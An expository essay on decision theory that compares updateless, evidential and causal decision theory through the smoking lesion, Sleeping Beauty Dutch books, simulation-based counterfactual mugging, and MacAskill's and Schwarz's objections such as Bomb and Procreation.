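AlephNeil claimed in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* that a UDT agent would smoke, because Dai's agent controls the text of its own program. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor reads the program but does not influence its contents. A lesion that makes people choose to smoke without changing what they want must have written part of the program before the agent had any control over it. According to AlephNeil, UDT would "wipe the slate clean" before deciding what the program should contain. The supposed correlation then disappears, and the lesion becomes an ordinary chance event.

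Reading a program does differ from writing part of it, and the recommendation to smoke follows from that difference. If the agent disregards everything that shaped her policy when she evaluates it, her probability of having the lesion stays at 0.5. But she is then intervening on her policy rather than conditioning on it. She changes the policy, follows the effects forward to anyone who reads it, and cuts its links to whatever came before it, much as she would under FDT.

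A commenter on the post said that reframing the smoking lesion to get the right answer "seems like cheating". The objection is fair if the reframing is meant to follow from maximising prior expected utility, because the prior in this problem includes the correlation. If AlephNeil's account describes how P_Y works, the reframing is legitimate, but UDT is no longer EDT applied to policies.

The answer can change what the agent does. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor only tests her for a gene and knows nothing about how she thinks. The gene is present in 99% of people who take one box and 1% of those who take both, and the predictor fills the opaque box for anyone who has it. If her policy is as good evidence about the gene as her action is, she still takes one box under updateless EDT. On AlephNeil's account, the gene came before the program, so she ignores the correlation and takes both. She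 also takes both under FDT, since the gene doesn't depend on the output of her decision function.

The payoffs and the predictor's accuracy are the same as in the standard problem, so an evidentialist will find it strange that her choice should depend on how the predictor achieves that accuracy. A defender of logical counterfactuals will answer that the gene is like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, except that it leads to money instead of cancer, and that taking one box to get evidence of the gene makes no more sense than abstaining from smoking to get evidence that one lacks the lesion.

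Suppose the agent conditions on her choice as an *intervention*, meaning that it originates outside the usual causes of her behaviour. The Causal Markov Condition, a standard axiom of causal modelling, implies that an intervention is independent of whatever it doesn't affect. Conditioning on her choice therefore leaves the probability of the lesion at 0.5, and EDT recommends smoking.

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern warns that the axiom does not guarantee this independence when she has "exotic evidence" about something she regards as causally downstream. Suppose she somehow knows that she will have a cough next year, and that both smoking and the lesion cause coughs. If she then decides not to smoke, she rules out one explanation of the cough, which makes the lesion more likely. Even without exotic evidence, the proposal works only because she assumes from the start that the lesion had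 no part in her choice.

### The tickle defence

The tickle defence applies if the lesion works by producing a craving that the agent can notice. Ellery Eells, a philosopher who defended EDT along these lines in the 1980s, objected that the smoking lesion problem otherwise requires people to be uncertain about their own desires.

Suppose 80% of people with the lesion have the craving, compared with 20% of those without it. Most people smoke if they have the craving and abstain if they don't, and the rare exceptions are unrelated to the lesion. About 80% of smokers and 20% of abstainers then have the lesion, which is very close to the original figures. But an EDT agent who notices a craving already puts her chance of having the lesion at 0.8, and this stays the same whether or not she smokes. Smoking is worth −799,000 and abstaining −800,000, so she smokes.

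This defence seems to be unavailable to an updateless agent, because she doesn't update on the craving. In fact she doesn't need to. The craving is now something she observes, so her policies are rules for responding to it. The lesion affects whether she has a craving but not which rule she follows, and her chance of having it is 0.5 under every policy:

| Policy | Prior expected utility |
|---|---|
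| Always smoke | −499,000 |
| Smoke only with a craving | −499,500 |
| Smoke only without a craving | −499,500 |
| Never smoke | −500,000 |

She always smokes, as she would under ordinary EDT. The two conditions that guarantee this agreement both hold. Her policy is no evidence about whether she will have a craving, and how she fares after noticing one doesn't depend on what she would have done without it.

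Updateless EDT's recommendation therefore depends on whether the lesion affects what she observes or her policy. A craving she can notice is one of her observations. A lesion that affects how she weighs her cravings, or how much she trusts arguments about lesions, would help determine her policy. In that case, she would again compare −799,000 with −200,000.

The tickle defence is also a problem for evidentialists who want to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a version of EDT that uses this defence to justify smoking will also take both boxes. If the agent can notice her inclination to take one box, and the forecast depended only on that inclination, her actual choice gives her no further evidence about the money. An updateless agent doesn't have this problem when the predictor has forecast her policy, because the forecast depends on that policy and she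 still uses the prior connection between the two after noticing her inclination.

### Who could face this problem?

The percentages in the smoking lesion problem describe how people behave, but people's behavior also depends on the decision theory they follow. If everyone in the population followed EDT and believed the percentages, nobody would smoke, and the statistic that 80% of smokers have the lesion would describe no one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent's probability distribution "lies to her". For it to be accurate, she would have to live among people who decide differently from her, without knowing it.

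The same objection applies to CDT. Causal agents with these preferences all smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. A causal agent who knows this about herself should conclude either that the percentages are false or that they don't apply to people like her. Neither sort of agent can have accurate beliefs about herself and still face the problem as stated.

We can make this objection precise by treating a decision problem as a procedure we can run with any decision rule. We insert a rule, see how often each outcome occurs, and check whether these frequencies match the probabilities we gave the agent. If they match, the problem is *calibrated* for that rule. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes passes this test from the prior standpoint, because an agent can know, before she looks, how often people with her rule find the second box full. The smoking lesion problem fails because it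 fixes the relation between smoking and the lesion in advance, so the rule cannot affect who smokes.

Suppose everyone follows EDT but occasionally does the opposite by accident, and the accidents are unrelated to the lesion. If everyone otherwise abstains, the only smokers are people who had accidents, and half of them have the lesion. Smoking is then worth −499,000 and abstaining −500,000, so EDT recommends smoking. If everyone otherwise smokes, the figures are the same and they continue to smoke, so EDT agrees with CDT when its beliefs are accurate.

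This is a good reason not to count the traditional smoking lesion against EDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the example. But this is not a complete defence of EDT, because real people often have wrong beliefs about themselves, and a theory of rational choice should have some advice for them. Still, when a wrong belief leads to a bad outcome, it is hard to know how much to blame the decision theory.

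The example can also be repaired. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal version, the lesion affects what people want. People with the lesion value smoking at 1,000, and everyone else values it at −1. Nobody can tell by introspection which group they are in, but their desires still determine what they choose. Suppose half the population has the lesion, everyone follows EDT, and people without the lesion smoke only by accident, 1% of the time.

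Someone with the lesion would prefer to smoke as long as smoking raises their estimate of the probability that they have the lesion by less than 0.001. If people with the lesion also smoked 1% of the time, smoking would be no evidence of the lesion, so they would all want to smoke. If they smoked much more often, smoking would be strong evidence of the lesion and they would want to stop. They are indifferent when they smoke about 1.004% of the time. At that rate their beliefs are accurate, and about 99% of them give up a pleasure worth 1,000 and get cancer anyway.

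Using the prior doesn't help them, because they have no observation to ignore. The tickle defence doesn't help either, because they can't notice the relevant desire. They would smoke if they followed CDT or FDT. So conditioning and counterfactuals can lead to different choices even when agents don't update and have accurate beliefs.

The case is still strange, since the agent's desires enter her calculation but not her beliefs. This kind of ignorance can harm causal agents too. Imagine a drink that makes people ill unless they have a certain gene. People with the gene like the taste, which is worth 10 to them, and people without it don't, so they have no reason to drink it. Illness is worth −100. A causal agent who likes the drink but can't tell that she does puts her chance of having the gene at 0.5. Her expected utility from drinking is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (10 − 100) = −40, so she refuses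 a drink that would not have harmed her. An evidential agent reasons that only people with the gene choose the drink, so she must have the gene if she chooses it, and she drinks it safely.

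## What happens when the agent may be one of several copies?

John, the prisoner in Torture, doesn't know whether he is in round 1 or round 2. His belief about this is a *self-locating belief*, a belief about which of several possible instances of oneself one is, or what moment it is. Such beliefs can make an EDT agent count the same evidence twice. They can also lead her to updateless verdicts she would otherwise reject, if she thinks she may be a simulation that a predictor is running.

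The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, in the form Adam Elga gave it in 2000. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell the wakings apart. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed tails?

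*Thirders* assign probability 2/3 to tails and 1/3 to heads, because over many runs of the experiment two-thirds of the wakings follow tails. *Halfers* assign 1/2 to each, because she was going to wake at least once however the coin landed, so waking gives her no evidence about the coin.

### Bets on waking

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a bet that wins $1 if the coin landed tails and loses $3 if it landed heads. If her policy is to accept, she wins twice on tails and loses once on heads, so by the prior the policy is worth

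0.5 × 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.50

An updateless agent refuses. Now suppose Beauty follows EDT, gives tails 2/3, and is sure that she decides in the same way at every waking. If she accepts now and the coin landed tails, she accepts on the other day as well and wins $2 in total. She calculates

2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = +0.33

So she accepts a bet that loses money on average. She has counted the second waking twice, first when it raised her probability of tails from 1/2 to 2/3 and again when it doubled the winnings. If she gives tails a probability of 1/2, she counts the second waking only in the payoff and gets an expected value of −$0.50, the same as updateless decision theory.

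A causal decision theorist treats her decision on the other day as fixed and considers only the bet in front of her. She therefore needs the thirder's belief, because otherwise she doesn't count the second waking at all. This table compares the agents' values for the bet, and shows how large a loss on heads each would risk for the same $1 on tails:

| Agent | Value of accepting | Largest loss she would risk |
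|---|---|---|
| Updateless | −$0.50 | $2 |
| EDT, tails 1/2 | −$0.50 | $2 |
| CDT, tails 2/3 | −$0.33 | $2 |
| EDT, tails 2/3 | +$0.33 | $4 |
| CDT, tails 1/2 | −$1.00 | $1 |

The last two agents are vulnerable to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent will accept one by one even though together they guarantee a loss. For example, suppose a bookie offers a bet on Sunday to the EDT agent who gives tails 2/3. The bet wins $2.60 on heads and loses $2.40 on tails, which is slightly better than fair, so she accepts. She then accepts the $3 bet whenever she wakes. Her total is $2.60 − $3 on heads and $2 − $2.40 on tails, a loss of 40 cents either way.

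Christopher Hitchcock constructed a Dutch book against halfers in 2004. The Sunday bet wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads, and the bet at each waking wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Accepting everything loses 5 however the coin lands. But a halfer who follows EDT turns down the waking bet, because she expects to win 10 on heads and lose 20 on tails. Only a halfer who follows CDT is caught. (She is indifferent to these bets, but the bookie can adjust them slightly so that she prefers to accept.)

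Rachael Briggs generalised this in 2010. As Conitzer (2015) explains in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Briggs proved that halfers who follow EDT and thirders who follow CDT are both immune to Dutch books in problems of this type. Both accept a bet when

Σ P(W) · N(W) · X(W) > 0

The sum is over the possible worlds W. P(W) is the prior probability of the world, N(W) is the number of times Beauty wakes in it, and X(W) is what one bet pays there. The EDT halfer multiplies the payoff by N(W), while the CDT thirder multiplies the probability by N(W). The left-hand side is also the prior expected utility of a policy of accepting the bet, so both agents bet as an updateless agent would.

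Bets therefore can't show what Beauty should believe unless we first know which decision theory she should follow. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer position against Hitchcock's Dutch book by arguing that CDT isn't suitable for this problem. A thirder can equally use the bets to argue that EDT is the unsuitable theory.

### Rooms of different colours

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer's Dutch book varies that information, and EDT agents are vulnerable to it whether they are halfers or thirders.

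In his version, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she again has no memory of Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a ticket worth 42 if the second coin produces a grey room. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket worth 33 if the second coin doesn't produce a grey room.

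| Rooms on Monday and Tuesday | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Gain from the first ticket | 22 | −20 | −20 | 22 |
| Gain from tickets bought on waking | −24 | 18 | 18 | −24 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The first ticket is worth buying because its expected gain is 1. Suppose she buys it and then wakes in a white room. This rules out only "black, grey". Each of the other three cases includes exactly one waking in a white room, so halfers and thirders agree that each now has a probability of 1/3. The chance that there is no grey room is therefore 2/3.

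Nothing about the two colours gives her a reason to treat them differently. Buying in the white room is therefore strong evidence that she also buys in the black one. If there is no grey room, she expects to gain 9 twice, and if there is, she expects to lose 24 once:

2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4

So she buys, and by the same reasoning she buys in the black room. Under the prior, this policy has an expected value of 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3, so an updateless agent who has bought the first ticket buys no more. A CDT agent who has seen the white room also declines, because she counts only the ticket in front of her, which has an expected value of 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2.

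When the EDT agent considers what she does in black rooms, she includes the cases where buying there makes money. Because she has seen a white room, she leaves out "black, grey", where buying in the black room loses money. An updateless agent doesn't rule out that case, so she counts the losses from both colours.

The EDT agent could escape the Dutch book by denying that her choice in a white room tells her anything about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we should expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless we know of some relevant difference. We could add to the story that a brain examination showed that the colour of the room doesn't influence how Beauty makes decisions. With these amounts, the Dutch book works as long as Beauty is more than two-thirds confident that her two choices match.

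This bookie only needs to know the colour of the room. He could go to sleep and lose his memory along with Beauty, and she could know his whole plan in advance. It would be less troubling if he knew something that she didn't. For example, someone who knew that it was Monday could easily exploit a thirder by selling her a bet on tails only once, when he would otherwise have to sell it to her twice.

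The problem also arises without memory loss. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two psychological twins, one waking only in white rooms and the other only in black rooms. They share a bank account and can't communicate. The twin in the white room calculates the same +4, and together they make the same sure loss. Conitzer is more cautious about calling a pair of agents irrational, but points out that in the usual examples of rational agents who end up worse off together, the agents want different things, whereas the twins want the same thing.

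### Double counting without memory loss

The double counting can also occur when the number of agents is the same in every possible world. Suppose a very large universe contains 10,000 copies of an agent, all of whom care only about the copies' total winnings. Each copy is 50% confident in a mathematical statement and has a calculator that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors. Each copy whose calculator shows "true" can take a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false.

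One copy sees "true" and updates to 99%. If the statement is true, 9,900 copies see "true" and bet as she does. If it is false, only 100 do. Under EDT, accepting is worth

0.99 × 9,900 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 × 1,000 = +8,801

By the prior, it is worth

0.5 × 9,900 × 1 − 0.5 × 100 × 1,000 = −45,050

An EDT agent uses the calculator's accuracy twice, first when she updates on its answer and again when she counts how many copies would have seen the same answer. She would therefore risk up to $9,801 to win $1, although a 99% reliable calculator only justifies risking $99. If she cared only about her own money, she wouldn't include the other copies' winnings, and she would correctly refuse to risk more than $99.

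She could avoid the mistake by reasoning like a halfer. With this many copies, some would almost certainly see "true" even if the statement were false, so she learns only that at least one copy sees "true", which rules nothing out. If she keeps her probability at 1/2, EDT gives the same answer as the prior. Remaining only 50% confident after looking at a reliable calculator is strange, but her bets still take account of what it shows, since she will risk up to $99. As with Dai's urn, the evidence affects the choice even though the agent never updates.

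She might instead include the copies who see "false". If they are offered the mirror-image bet and accept whenever she does, then 9,900 copies win $1 and 100 lose $1,000 whether or not the statement is true. The total is −$90,100, so she refuses. Treating copies with different observations as deciding alike prevents double counting here, but it causes trouble in the coloured rooms. So an agent who keeps updating can't be safe just by always including such copies or always leaving them out.

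Thirding combined with EDT has an even stranger consequence if the agent can make copies of herself. Suppose she wants to give as much as possible to charity. She can donate $10 now or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. She plans that, if she wins, she will make 1,000 copies of herself, each believing that it is about to decide whether to buy the ticket. Thirding weights each outcome by the number of instances in her position, so if she buys, her probability of winning is

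(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.91

The ticket now seems to be worth $91 to the charity, although it is worth $1 by the prior. Making the copies doesn't affect the draw, so she is managing the news, like the prisoner who pays to see more red lights.

### When the agent may be a simulation

Self-locating beliefs lead EDT away from the updateless answer in these examples, but they can also lead EDT to it. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging makes its forecast by simulating the agent. If the coin lands heads, the predictor runs one simulation in which it tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for $100. If the simulated agent pays, the real one gets $10,000.

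An agent who hears that the coin landed tails can no longer be sure that it did. She may be the real agent after tails or the simulated agent after heads. There is one instance in each case, so halfers and thirders agree that heads has a probability of 1/2. Both instances decide alike, so under EDT paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × (−100) = 4,950

and refusing is worth nothing. She pays, for the same $4,950 that an updateless agent calculates from the prior.

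The same idea applies to the transparent boxes. Suppose a perfect predictor simulates the agent seeing a full box. If she sees a full box and takes both boxes, she must be in the simulation, and the real agent will find the box empty. Taking one box is therefore worth $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 for taking both. EDT can also now condition on taking both boxes after seeing a full one, because the simulated agent can do this.

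An EDT agent's choice can depend on how she divides her belief between instances of herself when the number of instances varies with the coin flip. Suppose the prize in counterfactual mugging is only $50, and the predictor runs 1,000 simulations of her if the coin lands heads. Under the prior probabilities, paying is worth 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 100 = −$25. If she weights heads by its number of instances, she gives it a probability of 1,000/1,001, values paying at almost $50, and pays. If she gives heads a probability of 1/2, she values paying at −$25 and refuses.

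XOR blackmail shows the same split with a single simulation. Suppose the predictor always simulates the agent reading the letter, and sends it to the real agent only under the usual conditions. Someone reads the letter in every possible world, so a halfer learns nothing from it. Her probability of termites stays at 1% whatever she does, so she gets the same figures as an updateless agent and refuses. A thirder gives double weight to the worlds in which the real agent reads the letter too:

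Pay: (0.01 × 1,000,000 + 2 × 0.99 × 1,000) / (0.01 + 2 × 0.99) = 6,020

Refuse: (2 × 0.01 × 1,000,000) / (2 × 0.01 + 0.99) = 19,802

So she still pays. EDT needs both the simulation and the halfer's way of updating to reach the updateless verdict here.

### When the simulation argument fails

When the predictor relies on letters from the agent's former employers instead of a simulation, nobody hears a request for $100 if the coin lands heads. An EDT agent who knows this and hears the request can be sure the coin landed tails, so she refuses. An updateless agent still pays if the forecasts are accurate enough.

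*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* considers whether the agent should identify with the forecast anyway. The argument for doing so is that whether she could be a given thing depends only on how it behaves, and an accurate forecast always matches what she does. This is hard to believe in the case of the letters, because a stack of references contains no one who is wondering whether to pay $100.

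The simulated agent must also care about what happens to the real one. If she wants money only for the instance now deciding, the $10,000 is no use to her when she is in the simulation, so she has no reason to pay.

The argument does not necessarily fail if she can tell whether she is in a simulation, perhaps because the simulated banknotes all have the same serial number. EDT then recommends paying in the simulation and refusing in reality. If the forecast depends only on what the simulated agent does, updateless EDT recommends the same, because this policy wins the prize on heads without paying on tails and is worth $5,000.

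### Causal decision theory and the ex ante optimal policy

The possibility of being simulated can also bring CDT's verdicts closer to those of updateless decision theory. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, suppose the agent gives equal probability to being real and to being the predictor's simulation. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real agent's box. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500 more than two-boxing, so a CDT agent takes one box.

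*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* then considers a predictor with 75% accuracy. We can model it as tossing a coin, filling the box at random on heads, and simulating the agent on tails. She decides once on heads and twice on tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. She assigns probability 1/4 to being the simulation if she is a halfer and 1/3 if she is a thirder.

If the opaque box can contain a million dollars, a CDT agent takes only that box whether she is a thirder or a halfer. If it can contain only $2,500, her choice depends on which she is. Calculated from the prior, taking one box is worth $1,875 and taking both is worth $1,625. A thirder calculates that one-boxing is worth 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000 = $167 more than two-boxing, so she takes one box, which is also the better choice under the prior. A halfer calculates the difference as 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4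 × $1,000 = −$125, so she takes both. As with the bets, CDT here agrees with the prior calculation only if the agent is a thirder.

The paper by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer asks how far this extends. It describes each predictor or twin by a *dependence function*, which gives the probabilities of its acts for each way the agent might randomise between her own. A policy is *ratifiable* under CDT if an agent who expects to follow it everywhere else has no reason to depart from it now. The ex ante optimal policy here is the one that updateless EDT selects. The main results are:

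- If the dependence function is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients, a fixed number of simulations can reproduce it exactly. A CDT agent who applies thirding to the simulations can ratify the ex ante optimal policy.
- If the function is only continuous, increasingly large numbers of simulations can approximate it, and some sequence of ratifiable policies approaches the set of ex ante optimal ones.
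- If it is differentiable, the agent doesn't need simulations. She can weight her chance of being each predictor or twin by how strongly it responds to small changes in her policy.
- If it has sudden jumps, there are problems in which no reasonable assignment of self-locating beliefs makes the ex ante optimal policy ratifiable. "Reasonable" here means that she gives some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, believes that her act makes the copy's matching act more likely, and gives none to situations that never occur.

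These results show that a CDT agent *can* follow the best policy, but they don't guarantee that she will. In one of the paper's examples, Dorothea must cooperate with her twin Theodora or betray her. Theodora wakes twice and decides each time, with no memory of the earlier waking, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Her choices partly follow Dorothea's, as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea at each waking and usually copied the majority. Three policies are ratifiable for Dorothea: cooperating with probability 0.88 (worth about 2.19), always betraying (about 2.08), and cooperating with probability 0.36 (about 1.68). The first is the best available policy and the last is the worst.

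*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies CDT with thirding and EDT with a form of halving in problems where an agent forgets things she once knew. The ex ante optimal policy is an equilibrium under both, but finding it is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every such problem efficiently. Finding an equilibrium under EDT with halving is also NP-hard. Equilibria under CDT with thirding correspond to policies that pass a standard test for being unimprovable by small changes, and one can search for them with methods that improve a policy step by step.

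The two equilibria differ when the agent might face two decisions in a row and can't tell them apart. For example, a driver's route has two identical exits, and she can't remember whether she has already passed one. Leaving at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. If she is a CDT agent who expects always to leave, she is sure that she is at the first exit. Driving on this once would take her to the second, where she would leave and get 0 instead of 1, so she leaves at the first. An EDT agent assumes that she does the same at both exits, so she compares 2 with 1 and drives on.

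EDT with halving has a similar weakness across *different* observations, because Tewolde and colleagues' version holds fixed what the agent would do after observing something else. In the coin problem with $10 and $20, asking for $10 on both sides is still an equilibrium. CDT, EDT and UDT are therefore not fully equivalent, even when the agent has the right self-locating beliefs. In problems where the results apply, the best policy passes all three tests, but only UDT 1.1 and updateless EDT always select it.

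To pass those tests, the agent may also have to doubt what she can plainly see. Suppose twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours. Each can tell from her shoes which twin she is, so a CDT agent betrays the other even if she is sure that they choose alike. She can ratify cooperation only if she gives some probability to being the twin with the other shoes. An updateless agent can be certain about the colour of her shoes, because she chooses between policies without using that information.

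## Is updateless choice only evidential choice applied to a different question?

When an agent sees a million dollars in the second transparent box, EDT tells her to take both boxes and UDT tells her to take one. Some philosophers deny that the theories really disagree, because EDT answers "which act is best?" and UDT answers "which policy is best?", so both can be right. Abram Demski, a researcher who defends updateless reasoning, argues against this view in *Coherent Care*. He attributes one version of it to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, based on conversations with him, and finds a similar one in William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019).

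### Acts and policies

MacAskill points out that we can evaluate many things besides acts, including dispositions, rules and characters. He suggests that in each case, the right one is whichever maximises expected utility. He prefers a causal version of this idea. In the prisoner's dilemma, he says, betraying the other prisoner can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, perhaps because other people can recognise such a person and give her more chances to cooperate.

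An evidentialist can likewise consistently say of the transparent boxes that taking both is the better act once the agent sees a full box, but that taking one is the better policy.

However, taking one is the better policy only if she evaluates it as of a time before she looked. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) makes this objection to MacAskill's proposal. In counterfactual mugging, an agent who knows that the coin landed tails gains nothing by evaluating her dispositions instead of her acts, because she has already ruled out heads. Under UDT, she therefore asks which policy was best before she looked. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* treats the relation between choices made before and after receiving information as a separate dimension from how an agent supposes that she takes an option.

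UDT ranks policies and also tells the agent to perform the act that the best policy assigns. MacAskill mentions rule-consequentialism, a moral theory with the same structure, which judges rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best rules. Under such a theory, the right act need not be the one with the best consequences. An evidentialist could agree with an updateless agent about every number in the problem and still take both boxes, so the two theories give conflicting advice even though their rankings are compatible.

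MacAskill concludes that functional decision theory is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT, which evaluate acts directly. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) similarly claims that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions are desirable. One reader replied that the author was welcome to "define your way to victory". The objection seems right, since we can't learn how many boxes to take by deciding what to call a decision theory.

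### A loss the agent can see coming

MacAskill's main objection is that functional decision theory violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, an agent who is certain which state the world is in and what each act would get her should choose the act with the highest utility. EDT satisfies the principle because it conditions on everything she has observed. UDT violates it, as functional decision theory does, because it requires her to leave $1,000 that she can see.

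In his example, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor would have put the bomb in Left only after predicting that she would take Right, and such predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

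As a commenter noted, it matters which response the predictor forecast. If it was her response to seeing *no* bomb, UDT also tells her to take Right when she sees one, because what she does then has no bearing on the forecast. The objection requires a predictor who forecast her response to seeing a bomb. Suppose dying this way is as bad for her as losing D dollars. The expected costs of her two policies are then approximately

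Take Right on seeing a bomb: 100

Take Left on seeing a bomb: D / 10²⁴

Under UDT, she therefore takes Left, unless dying is worse for her than losing $10²⁶. Under EDT, she compares dying with losing $100 and takes Right.

Bomb has the same structure as blackmail with a real threat. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, uses a blackmail case in his 2018 review, *On Functional Decision Theory*. An agent can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the agent will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, because not being blackmailed "isn't on the table". If ruin costs the agent $1,000,000, UDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer is wrong about fewer than roughly one refuser in a million, but Schwarz can stipulate that the blackmailer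 is that reliable.

Demski replied to MacAskill that an agent who complains about the bomb is like a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and then called the bet irrational. The comparison helps defend the policy, but it is less helpful for defending the act, because the agent can still take Right, while a gambler who has lost can't take back the bet. The agent is more like a gambler who has lost but hasn't yet paid a debt that nobody will ever collect, and the dispute is about whether to pay it anyway.

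Another of MacAskill's examples is less successful. Suppose an agent thought she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He claims that she would choose avocado if she maximised expected utility by her prior. But if her prior probability of preferring avocado was 0.6, a policy of always choosing avocado gets her the better sandwich only 60% of the time, while a policy of choosing whichever she turns out to like gets it every time. As Demski pointed out, UDT therefore recommends the hummus. It recommends accepting a known loss only when the agent's response to one observation is connected with what happens in other cases.

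Schwarz admits that his judgement about blackmail is not much of an objection, because neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. A defender of UDT therefore needs to explain why an agent should accept a loss she could still avoid.

### Doing better on average

One defence is that agents who follow the best policy get more of what they want. Suppose 1,000 agents who take one box when the second is full, and 1,000 who always take both, face the transparent boxes with a 99% accurate predictor:

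| | Agents who take one box if it is full | Agents who always take both |
|---|---|---|
| See a full box | 990 agents, who get $1,000,000 each | 10 agents, who get $1,001,000 each |
| See an empty box | 10 agents, who get $1,000 each | 990 agents, who get $1,000 each |
| Average | $990,010 | $11,000 |

The first group is far richer on average, but the second group does at least as well in each row. The averages include agents who saw something different from what this agent sees, so we can't use those averages to determine whether she should update.

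Schwarz makes the related point that an agent who follows functional decision theory will seldom face blackmail but, once she does, will do worse than an agent who pays. In a 2019 comment, he accepts that selfish followers of functional decision theory often do better as a population. He thinks a somewhat better test would compare results across many decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them, though he doesn't claim he can prove this.

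His example called Procreation shows how odd the relevant population can be. An agent knows that having children would make her miserable, but she would much rather be miserable than not exist. She believes that her father faced the same choice and decided by the same theory. Suppose that not existing is worth 0, a miserable life 10 and a childless life 50, and that her father's choice matches hers 99% of the time. By a prior that doesn't take her existence for granted, the two policies are worth:

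Have children: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

Have none: 0.01 × 50 = 0.5

She therefore has children and is miserable. An EDT agent already knows that she exists, so she compares 10 with 50 and has no children. Among people who are alive, those with the updateless policy are all worse off. They do better on average only if we also count people who were never born.

Schwarz and MacAskill also object that success depends on the environment. If someone burned every follower of functional decision theory at the stake, people who followed another theory would do better. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by considering only "fair" problems, in which an agent's results depend on what she does or would do. MacAskill replies that they don't define this class. Demski answers that fairness is easy to define for single-player games that can be drawn as a tree. Such a tree can represent rewards for an agent's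 choices but not for the theory behind them, and UDT picks the strategy with the highest expected utility according to the tree's probabilities. This makes the claim that UDT does best precise, but also close to true by definition.

An agent can sometimes get the same advantages by having different desires. Schwarz suggests that a person too proud to submit to blackmail would refuse to pay even under CDT, and predictors would learn to leave her alone. The same is true under EDT, because if giving in is worse for her than ruin, refusing has the higher expected utility even after the threat arrives. She doesn't need to ignore anything she knows. Pride doesn't help with the transparent boxes, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise.

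### Dynamic consistency

LessWrong's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* presents the theory as a solution to dynamic inconsistency, or having desires that conflict over time. Its example is people who care less about rewards the more distant those rewards are. They might value $100 in a week as much as $200 in two weeks, yet strongly prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. As the year passes, they will come to regret their original choice.

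An EDT agent can have a similar conflict even if her tastes never change, as when she commits to taking only one transparent box and regrets it when she sees the million. Demski argues that if followers of CDT and EDT could choose a procedure for their later decisions, they would often choose an updateless one, whereas a follower of UDT would choose UDT again. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study when agents keep their properties over time in this way and sketch results for several versions of UDT.

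But Sylvester Kollin, in a discussion on LessWrong, asked whether this kind of instability is a problem for a theory of rational choice at all, and suggested that assuming so may beg the question. An evidentialist has a good explanation for her change of mind, since she has learned what is in the box. Consistency also isn't enough to make a rule sensible. Someone who always carried out the plans she made when she was six would be consistent, but this would be a poor way to live.

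An EDT agent who had no chance to bind herself before looking can still ask why she should behave as though she had.

### Honouring a commitment

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* responds that she can bind herself now, without knowing which problems she will face, by resolving to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The essay calls this the "great commitment". Later, in Bomb, she takes Left out of loyalty to her past self. According to the essay, this gives the same recommendations as functional decision theory without the claim that taking Left is rational. Commitment theory covers how we should force our future selves to be irrational, and leaves the question of which choices are rational to decision theory.

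This is a version of the "different question" view in which the agent acts on the second answer. Whether a person could keep such a commitment with a bomb in front of her is an empirical question, as the essay acknowledges. She would still need a reason to keep it, unless she couldn't break it and so had no decision left to make.

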